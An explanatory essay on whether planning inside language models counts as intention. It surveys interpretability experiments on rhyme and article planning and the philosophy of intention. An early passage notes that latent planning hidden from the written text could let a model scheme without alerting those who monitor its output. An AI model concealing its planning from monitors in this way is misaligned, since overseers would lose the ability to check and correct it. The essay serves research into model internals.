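# Does foresight in a language model amount to intention?

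## Foresight, intention and how a language model writes

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first line of a rhyming couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced the model's internal computation, they found activity standing for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

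A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text comes next. A human poet who had the rhyme ready six words early, and wrote towards it, would intend to end the line on that word. Whether a model that does the same also intends it depends partly on what happens inside the network and partly on what an intention is. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind to philosophical assumptions that the parties often leave unstated, so two people can accept every measurement and still give opposite answers. The question also has some practical importance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that planning which never appears in the written text could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors that text.

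### Predicting, foreseeing, planning, intending

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, which evidence can support or refute. Foresight is a present state, in a person or a system, that carries information about what will come later, whether or not the state helps to bring it about. Somebody who drinks three coffees at ten in the evening foresees a bad night, but she has not planned one and does not intend one. In a language model, the prediction is the network's estimate of the next fragment of text. Foresight would be information inside the network about fragments beyond the next one.

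Planning requires more than foresight. Hanna and Ameisen reserve the term *latent planning* (planning in a network's internal activity, not in its written text) for a state that causes the later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. "The capital of Texas is Austin" doesn't meet their definition. A model may well have a state representing "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that state may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the state didn't shape the words leading up to "Austin". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes implicit planning as choosing the next fragment in preparation for a later one that the model predicts.

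To intend something is to be set on doing it or bringing it about, in a way that guides what one does. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adopts Cohen and Levesque's well-known definition, "choice with commitment", and distinguishes intending from wanting, since people can intend to exercise when they do not want to. Intending and planning usually go together, but either can occur alone. A chess commentator can work out how White could force mate without intending to checkmate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of intending to blink at three o'clock tomorrow afternoon, which requires no preparatory steps. So showing that the model planned its rhyme would not by itself show that the model intended it, though it would remove one reason for denying that it did.

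*Intentionality* is different from intention, though the two are often confused because the words are similar. Philosophers use it for the property of being about something. The belief that Oslo is in Norway has it, and so does a map of Oslo, although a map doesn't intend anything. Intentions have it too, because they are about what someone intends to do. Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), applies to language models the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that words are about the world when they perform their function by way of a mapping between the words and how things are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if the theory is true and fits the models, it leaves open whether they do any of this mapping intentionally.

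Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, the book behind much of the modern discussion, starts from three uses of the word "intention". The first is intention for the future, as when a writer intends to finish an article by the end of the month. The second is the intention with which someone acts, as when the writer types with the intention of producing an introduction. The third is intentional action, as when she types these words on purpose and not by leaning on the keyboard. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, stresses that these uses are related, unlike the two senses of "bank", and that an account of intention ought to explain how closely they connect. Anscombe's example of a man at a pump shows the connection, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* sets it out as a chain of questions. If we ask why the man is moving his arm up and down, the answer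 is that he is pumping water. If we ask why he is pumping water, the answer is that he wants to replenish the house's supply. If the questions continue long enough, the answers move from what he is doing now to what he is going to do.

All three kinds of intention may be present in the couplet. At the line break, the model may have an intention for the future, to end the next line on "rabbit". While it writes "like a", it may have an intention with which it writes those words. Once "rabbit" is on the page, we can ask whether the model wrote it intentionally. Experiments on planning bear mostly on the line break and the words in between, because a model could produce a rhyming last word without a plan.

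Anscombe also distinguishes intentions from predictions by whether a certain question "Why?" applies, one that asks for the speaker's reasons for acting rather than for evidence or causes. "I am going to fail this exam" can express either an intention or a prediction, and Speaks brings out the difference by imagining that someone asks the speaker to justify the remark. If the speaker answers "I've failed every other one in this class", that is evidence, and the remark was a prediction. The answer "I really want to annoy my parents" explains why failing looks attractive but gives no evidence about the exam, so the remark expressed an intention. A speaker might also reply "Because I always do what I want", which does look like evidence that the failure will happen, but it is evidence only if the speaker already intends to fail.

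### How the text comes about

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (dozens in a large model).

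Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two components. The first, attention, gathers information for each token from the tokens before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information about "class" to the position of "it". The second, the multi-layer perceptron, then processes each position separately. The resulting numbers at every position and layer are the model's *activations*. These change with every text, while the weights, which determine how the network transforms one set of numbers into the next, stay fixed after training.

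After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols, it computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", most of the probability may go to "be". A separate step, sampling, then picks one token. It can take the most probable token every time, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the couplet, or it can draw at random in line with the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the response is complete.

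A plan is possible in this loop even though the network never outputs a whole line or a draft of one. The activations at earlier positions remain available to attention, so a state that forms at the line break can affect every word after it.

The loop also makes predicting harder to distinguish from intending. When a language model generates text, its estimate of the next token determines, apart from the randomness of sampling, which token comes next. An internal estimate that the line will end in "rabbit" could therefore help to make the line end in "rabbit". By contrast, nobody confuses a weather forecast with an intention, because forecasters don't affect the weather.

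During *pretraining*, the network works through existing text, often trillions of words, and at each position an optimisation program compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. Pretraining thus rewards only putting high probability on what the writer actually wrote. The model's guesses don't affect the text, since the next token is already there.

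Pretraining can still favour looking ahead. Later positions draw on earlier ones through attention, so an adjustment that makes the state at a line break more useful for predicting the end of the next line will lower the penalty there. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model does nothing but predict tokens because developers pretrained it to predict them. The inference is mistaken because the objective that shaped a system is not a description of what the system learned to do, and because training continues after pretraining.

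Later training usually begins with curated examples of good responses, which teach the model the format of a conversation. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a scoring procedure grades them, perhaps using people's rankings of competing answers or checking whether a sum is correct. The training program then changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards text for meeting the scorer's standard, whether or not anyone has written such a text before.

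### Finding a state and finding out what it does

Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity that they can isolate and interpret as representing something. One way to find them is to train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the work of the model's own components using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million such units for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers then name a unit based on the passages that activate it most. The name "rabbit" is therefore a human interpretation of a pattern, and the transcoder only approximates the original network. The team estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

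*Probing* is a simpler method. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the model's activations alone. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a probe for truth. The probe is trained on the activations a model produces for labeled sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false). If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the activations carry information that correlates with truth. The simplest probes are linear. They compute softmax(Wh + b), where h is a vector of activations, W and b are learned from the examples, and softmax converts the result into probabilities.

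A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it, and sometimes the information is not what researchers took it to be. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Millière and Buckner report, trained probes to detect whether statements were true, then tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes did worse than chance, so they had evidently picked up something that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

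Being able to read a model's future words from its present state doesn't show that the model is planning them. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily read its future tokens from its present state, even though the model does no planning. Information can also be present without being used. Attention may routinely carry the sound of a rhyme to the line break, with no later computation reading it from that position. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the line break in large models from three families, but only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, relied on it there.

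To find out whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state. In *steering*, they add a pattern to the activations while the model is running, or suppress one. In *patching*, they run the model on one text, save the activations at a certain position and layer, and substitute them for the corresponding activations while the model runs on a second text. If the output shifts towards what would fit the first text, the substituted activations carried information that the model uses.

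Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", apparently by first representing Texas internally. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain unless the representation of Texas was a real step on the way to the answer.

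Interventions also have limits. Some work only at unnatural strengths. To make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to apply the new features at six times their ordinary strength, and a network altered that much may not be doing what it normally does. A deeper limit, which Millière and Buckner observe, is that probing and intervention together can establish that a state carries information and that the network uses it, but not that the state can be wrong. A representation must be able to misrepresent, and an intention must be able to go unfulfilled. We need a theory of what the state is supposed to do to tell when that has happened.

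### What would count as evidence

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* splits the question of whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions into two, one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act. Theories of intention differ over how much each matters, and some rely on neither. These theories fall into four broad kinds.

On a *functional* account, any state that plays the role of an intention is an intention, whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon. Iwan Williams takes this approach in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, using five properties from the philosophical literature. As Friedman and Duede list them, an intention has the function of making the world match its content, can concern distant outcomes, can be satisfied by many different outcomes, involves commitment, and belongs to a wider system of plans. Williams's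 verdict on language models is mixed. Steering and patching experiments are the natural evidence for a functional account, since they show what a state does. Friedman and Duede doubt that such experiments suffice, because two states that behave alike in one narrow test may differ only when the surroundings vary.

*Teleosemantic* accounts derive what a state represents from its proper function, which is the effect that explains why selection or learning kept it. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to, and a state in a language model can likewise have the function of producing a rhyme even when no rhyme appears. Proper function therefore provides a standard for error, which interventions do not. On these accounts, the decisive evidence is which of the state's effects led training to preserve it. On a strict version, a network with identical weights that formed by accident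 would have no intentions, whatever it wrote.

Under *interpretationism*, a system has an intention if the best overall explanation of its behaviour includes that intention. The evidence is the model's behaviour across many situations, which must show some coherence. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argue that people reliably recognise a model as answering a question, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. An interpretationist can find the "rabbit" feature interesting and still think that the case for or against intention does not depend on it.

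*First-person* accounts, which go back to Anscombe, start from the agent's knowledge of what she is doing, which she has without observing herself. Someone applying these accounts to a model would look for reports of its aims that have a source other than observation of its own output. This test is demanding because a language model takes in every word it has written as input for the next. A model asked why it wrote "like a starving rabbit" can read the couplet, as any reader can, and could give a good explanation from that alone.

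## Experiments that look for planning inside language models

Of the two conditions in Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, causing the later word is called *forward planning*, and shaping the earlier words to make room for it is called *backward planning*. Researchers have found forward planning in many models. Backward planning is harder to find, and researchers disagree about how much of it there is.

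### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning on a very small scale, in the choice between "a" and "an". They gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded the next word. To write "an" there, a model needs some sign that "accountant" is coming, because another noun, such as "bookkeeper", would take "a". The 458 descriptions covered professions and everyday objects. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, generated them, and the researchers filtered them by hand and rewrote them where necessary. They ran the test on Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba that range from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 32 billion (32B) parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

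In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". These strengthened other features that promote "an", making it the most likely next word. To test this, the researchers set the noun features to zero in cases where a model had correctly chosen "an", and the probability of "an" fell. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", they multiplied the noun features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. When the right article was "a", neither intervention made much difference, presumably because "a" is so common that a model writes it by default.

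The results depend heavily on size:

| Qwen-3 model | Writes "an" where the noun needs it | Features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Sometimes, and more often at 8B | Many when the model gets "an" right, far fewer when it gets it wrong |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Many in both cases |

When the researchers supplied the right article, even the small models often went on to the expected noun, so their failures don't come from being unable to produce it. In a parallel test with "is" and "are", small models subtracted correctly but still wrote that there "are 1 dog". They could work out the answer, but they didn't use it to choose the verb that came before it.

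The pattern for "accountant" might simply resemble the pattern for "an" and push the output towards it directly, which arguably wouldn't be planning. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features again while freezing all the others. Most of the effect disappeared, so it had run through the separate features for the article. The objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found the same mechanism.

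The ability is inconsistent, though. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that called for it, and few noun features were active. When the researchers injected the English noun features into unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. The researchers conclude that models learn to plan one common task at a time and have no general planning mechanism.

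### The carrot couplet

A March 2025 study by Anthropic researchers looked for planning over a longer span, in a rhyming couplet written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which features had contributed to "rabbit", the last word of the second line. Much of the contribution came from features active at the line break between the two lines, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for that rhyme, which activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit", and these raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The features for both words were active together, so it isn't obvious that the model had settled on one.

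When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit". They also injected features for an unrelated word, "green", taken from another poem, and the model ended lines on "green" even where it didn't rhyme. Across a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line on the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases.

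Some of the resulting lines read as if the model had intended the injected word from the start. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Other lines were clumsier, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". In a poem about rain, injecting "rabbit" produced a line that missed the target word and ended on "a timid hare", which suggests that the features represented some of the meaning of "rabbit" as well as the word itself.

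The evidence for backward planning is in the middle of the line. The researchers traced what had contributed to "like" in "like a starving rabbit" and found the same "rabbit" features. These had strengthened other features that are active before comparisons, such as "like a". When "rabbit" was suppressed, the middle of the line changed as well as the ending. The model wrote "was a powerful" instead of "was like a starving", which would not lead naturally to "habit". This is still some of the clearest evidence that a model has written towards a word it had not yet produced.

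The team also repeated the steering at different tokens, one at a time, and the last word changed only when they steered at the line break. But they steered with features for whole words, so the test doesn't show whether later positions also get the sound of the rhyme directly from the end of the first line.

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan. The 70% figure doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it measures how the model responds when someone else supplies the target word, not how often the model comes up with one itself.

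A good couplet does not prove that the model planned it, either. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan if it pointed to a word the model had not yet written, and if suppressing it changed the next word and at least one word in between and removed the later word. They called it improvisation if a feature affected the later word only when that word was due. No feature in this couplet met the test for planning. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et" and another to words of compulsion such as "had to grab", and the two combined to favour "habit" only when the last word was due.

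### Reading the rhyme and using it

Ma and Rui designed their experiment to test whether a model uses the rhyme at the line break or whether the rhyme is merely readable there. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from either the line break or the first token of the second line, then tested them on another 200. In Google's Gemma-3 models, probes predicted the word more accurately from the line break at every size, and the advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the line break had a clear advantage in the largest models but not in the smaller ones.

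The researchers then tried patching, using pairs of first lines that differed only in the rhyme word. In one pair, the lines ended "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". The researchers saved the activations from the "fear" version at the line break and put them into the run on the "fright" version. In Gemma-3-27B, at the most effective layer, 63% of the second lines now rhymed with the word from the other version. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did.

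Patching the rhyme word itself worked in all three models, which is less surprising because it is close to changing the word in the input. Qwen and Llama apparently retrieve the sound from "fright" whenever they need it. The rhyme can still be read at the line break, but these two models don't depend on that copy.

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme word matters in the early layers. Around layer 30 its influence drops, and the line break becomes the position that matters. Ma and Rui traced this shift to attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer and each move information between positions. Patching any single head had no effect. When they sent the other rhyme through five heads together, 57% of the lines changed their rhyme, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

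The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of first lines, and success varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. A separate steering experiment used ten rhyme sounds and many more examples. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases. Together, these results are good evidence that this model uses the line break. But the experiments measured only how the line ended, which tests forward planning. They don't show whether the words in between changed to suit the new rhyme.

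### Does the rhyme shape the rest of the line?

Maar and colleagues also examined the words leading up to the rhyme, in 23 open models from 1B to 32B parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they calculated the difference between the average activations for first lines ending in one sound and those ending in the other. They then steered the models by adding 1.5 times that difference to the activations at a single token. After a first line about a house of "reddish brick", Gemma2 9B normally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards rhymes with "pain", it favoured "sun and rain" over "every trick".

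This steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break its effect was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui's finding for Gemma3 27B and extends it to Gemma2 9B. Even Gemma3 27B didn't depend on the line break alone. It could still plan its rhyme well when the researchers blocked its attention to either the line break or the last word, and failed only when they blocked both.

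To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from each second line and asked the model to finish the line without seeing the first. The fragment "And stood for years, enduring every" gives no sign that it comes from a rhyme. If the model still completes it with "trick", or another word with that sound, more often than chance would predict, the earlier words must make that rhyme more likely. Every model produced the expected rhyme more often than chance. Lines that the models had written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

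Hanna and Ameisen came to a less favourable conclusion about Qwen-3. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for another rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14B model normally rhymes around 60% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain, but these changes didn't seem to help the model reach the new rhyme. With the steering still on, it was as likely to get there from its original line as from the rewritten one. Hanna and Ameisen took this as evidence of forward planning without much backward planning.

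Both results could be right because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two versions, which may have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect a weaker effect. But a line can pass their test even if only its last few words set up the rhyme. When they traced the effect in four examples from Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of it and mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

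Qwen-3 shows similar late preparation. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for one specific upcoming word, such as a "night" feature active before the model finished "in the night". They injected such features into simple stories and checked whether the output contained the word, stayed coherent and led up to the word, as "had a recurring" leads up to "dream". Even in the 14B model, only 10% of outputs did all three. The open models in these studies seem to represent the rhyme from the first line but to do much of the steering towards it in the last few words.

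The models may also be planning a sound rather than a word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between rhyme sounds could. If these states are intentions, the smaller model's intention is closer to "end on something like *-ight*" than to "end on *night*".

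Backward planning is easier to see in answers to questions. Maar and colleagues paired nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and steered models from one answer towards the other. All 23 models shifted towards the article that fits the new noun before they reached the noun itself.

A small test with Gemma3 27B checks whether the model plans its answer before choosing the verb that precedes it. If there were 7 keys and 4 got lost, the model should write that there "are 3". Steering it towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. To check whether "1" appeared only because it agrees with "is", the researchers typed "is" themselves and let the model continue without steering. It never wrote "1", so in this example, at least, the steering had changed the planned answer as well as the verb. But the example was a favourable one, and across the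 whole set of questions steering changed the number less than 10% of the time.

### How far ahead models look

The first line of a rhyming couplet determines what sort of word must end the second, so couplets are more predictable than ordinary prose. Ma and Rui took passages from a large general collection of text, let models continue them, and trained probes to predict each coming token from the activations at an earlier one. Accuracy fell with every extra token of distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In the couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and there the probes did far better.

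Models may still have information about what lies beyond eight tokens. The probes had to predict the exact token, and a model might encode the topic of its next paragraph without encoding any of the words. Pochinkov and colleagues, whose work Nainani and colleagues summarise, found information about topic at the line break between paragraphs.

Dong and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2025. They trained probes to predict properties of a model's whole response before the model had written any of it, and took the probes' success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Using the activations at the last token of the request, a probe could predict fairly well which of four animals Llama-3 8B would choose. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all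 the activations at that token with those from a request that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original animal usually remained.

The information might be spread over several tokens, in which case patching one would not be enough. But the stories don't seem to have needed a plan. One introduced "a small, curious fox", and many other animals could be small and curious, so nothing before "fox" had to be chosen to fit it.

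Looking ahead is more useful when writing computer code, because an early choice can rule out a correct program. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming exercises that Gemma-2-2B could solve. Their method classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not clearly classify the rest. In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. When it wrote a comma inside the sorting command, a feature already pointed to the "1" that would specify the second item eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, the "1" never appeared and the program failed its tests. The researchers found no clear rule for when the model planned. It could plan for one token and improvise the next, so there may be no single answer to whether a given model plans.

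Models that look further ahead don't always rhyme better. Maar and colleagues measured how early in a line their steering first changed the model's preferred next word. Among models that rhymed reliably, an earlier change wasn't associated with better rhymes. Sometimes a model produced a suitable rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end.

### Preparation or by-product?

Before most of these experiments, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* why a model would carry information about later words at all. They considered two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something useless for the present word because it will be useful later. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the present word, and this happens to help with later words too.

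The difference lies in the training signal. Write Lⱼ for the penalty on the prediction made at position j, and θᵢ for the weights as the model uses them at position i. (They are the same weights everywhere, but it helps to keep track of where they act.) The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is then a sum over pairs of positions:

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i train the model to predict the present token well. The terms with j > i train its computation at position i to help with later predictions, which makes pre-caching possible. Wu and colleagues trained models without the j > i terms, which they called myopic training. If ordinary models do much better than myopic ones, preparing for later tokens must matter.

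The first experiment used an artificial task with a stream of random numbers. At each step the right answer was usually the current number x, but with probability p it was a sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. An ordinary small transformer learned to compute each sine as soon as the number arrived, before it was needed. It did this even when p was 0.01, where a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. The myopic models performed little better than a program that always answers zero. So transformers can learn to prepare when the task requires it.

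Ordinary language seemed to involve much less pre-caching. Wu and colleagues found little of it in small models the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), and they favoured the breadcrumbs explanation. But pre-caching mattered more in larger models, and it was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B (2023).

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds another possible source, *circuit sharing*. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a feature that training develops for one position can also appear at others where it has no use. A rhyme feature might therefore appear at the line break only because the same weights compute it at the end of the line, where it is useful. When Rofin and colleagues examined a pretrained language model, the features with the most and the least influence on later tokens both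 tended to involve formal material such as code. This suggests that the source varies from feature to feature.

Breadcrumbs may sound like an alternative to planning, but a state can be both. The "accountant" feature is useful immediately, because it helps the model to predict "an". Even myopic training could reward that. Yet the feature also meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are explanations of why training produced a state, whereas latent planning is about what the state does when the model writes. (Whether a state that training rewarded for its predictions can aim at an outcome is a further question.)

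What Gemma-3-27B does at the line break looks more like pre-caching, in which a model computes information at one token because it will help predict later ones. The sound of a rhyme probably does little to help the model predict the first word of the next line, yet five attention heads carry that sound to the line break. But Ma and Rui studied the finished model, not how it was trained, so they can't rule out circuit sharing.

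Pretraining may even discourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that fails to foresee "accountant" and predicts "a" receives a small penalty, and then the training text supplies "an" anyway. A model that learns from its own writing, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from its mistake. They suggest that such training encourages planning more.

Some evidence suggests that training after pretraining helps models plan. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions than in versions that had only been pretrained. Nainani and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemma-2-2B on exercises that the instruction-trained one could solve. The pretrained version solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. It did plan, but sometimes for the wrong thing. In an exercise that called for a mathematical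 formula, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the right formula. They concluded that the later training had refined the model's planning, not created it.

### Newer and larger models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Qwen-3 and Gemma 3 from 2025. The largest open model, Llama-3.1-70B, has 70 billion parameters. This is partly because researchers outside the companies need models whose activations they can inspect and change. Maar and colleagues also note that training the kind of transcoder used on Haiku takes days on an expensive processor, even for a model of modest size.

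Planning generally increases with size in these studies, so results from small models may understate how much current ones plan. Larger models don't always plan more, though. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but made almost no use of the rhyme at the line break.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from 2026. They used two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a description in English, and the other turns the description back into an activation. They trained the two together so that the final activation would match the original as closely as possible. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

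These descriptions can include invented details, so the team tested this one by steering. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference at the line break. Opus 4.6 then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

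This suggests that a much newer model, Opus 4.6, also represents its rhyme early and uses it. But the experiment used only one couplet, which had been public for about a year. Without steering, Opus 4.6 completed it with exactly the line Haiku had written, so it may have been recalling a published example rather than composing a new line. Repeating the experiment with an unpublished couplet would help to distinguish these possibilities.

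## When a representation aims at an outcome rather than predicting it

A state that represents "rabbit" at the line break could be a forecast of how the line will end or an aim to end it that way. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world and is wrong if it doesn't, whereas with an intention, the world is supposed to come to match the state.

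### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe illustrated the difference with two lists. A man goes round a shop buying what is on his shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. If neither makes a mistake, the lists are identical. But suppose both lists say "butter" and the basket contains margarine. The detective's record is wrong, and he can fix it by crossing out "butter". The shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list, because nothing is wrong with it. He picked up the wrong item and has to go back for the butter.

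The detective could write his list in advance if he knew the shopper's habits well enough. Both lists would be about the future, but they would still fail in different ways. Iwan Williams gives a simpler example in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief on finding none, whereas someone who intends to put beer there should go and buy some.

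### A forecast that produces what it forecasts

During pretraining, a language model is like the detective listing what a shopper puts in a basket. The text already exists, and adjusting the weights is like correcting the list to match the basket. When the model generates text, its estimate has no independent text to match, because the estimate largely determines what the text will be. If the network gives "rabbit" a probability of 80% and the sampling step picks "habit", this doesn't refute the estimate, and it isn't obvious that it frustrates an aim either.

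A state that concerns a later word can at least fail to match what comes. When Anthropic's researchers injected "green" at the line break, the text changed to fit the state. That looks like the shopper's direction of fit, but a pure forecaster would behave in the same way. By the rules of probability,

P(next word | text so far) = Σₑ P(e | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, e),

where e stands for each possible ending of the line. Suppose someone is guessing, word by word, a couplet that another person has written. The more confident she is that the line ends in "rabbit", the more probability she should give to phrases that lead up to it, such as "like a". Injecting "green" is like making her more confident of that ending, so words that lead up to "green" become more probable too. (A network can behave in this way without calculating the sum explicitly.) If a program then builds the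 line out of these estimates, the line will head for "green", even though the calculation is the same one that she would use to guess at somebody else's poem.

Backward planning is therefore compatible with either direction of fit. Someone who thinks the model has an intention can respond that a state can be both a prediction and an intention, or look for a better test of when a state is aimed at an outcome.

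### Could an intention be a kind of prediction?

In Anscombe's usage, predictions include orders and expressions of intention as well as what she calls "estimates of the future". Her example is a doctor who tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. The same sentence can inform the patient, give the nurse an order and express the doctor's decision. On this usage, saying that a language model "only predicts" does not rule out that it is expressing an intention.

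*Cognitivists* about intention hold that an intention is a belief, or at least involves one. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, attribute the weaker version to Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman, who hold that someone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. According to Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold the stronger version, which identifies the intention with the belief. Velleman distinguishes accepting something as true in order to reflect a truth that holds anyway from accepting it in order to make it true. For him, an intention is an expectation of the second kind, which is self-fulfilling. For example, my expecting to go for a walk this afternoon helps cause me to go.

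This fits surprisingly well with how a model generates text. Marušić and Schwenkler, who defend the stronger version, point out that if an action is up to someone, whether she will do it has no answer independent of the one she gives. Similarly, the model's own computation settles how its couplet will end, so there is no independent fact for the model to get right or wrong. On a cognitivist view, then, the "rabbit" state could be both a prediction and an intention.

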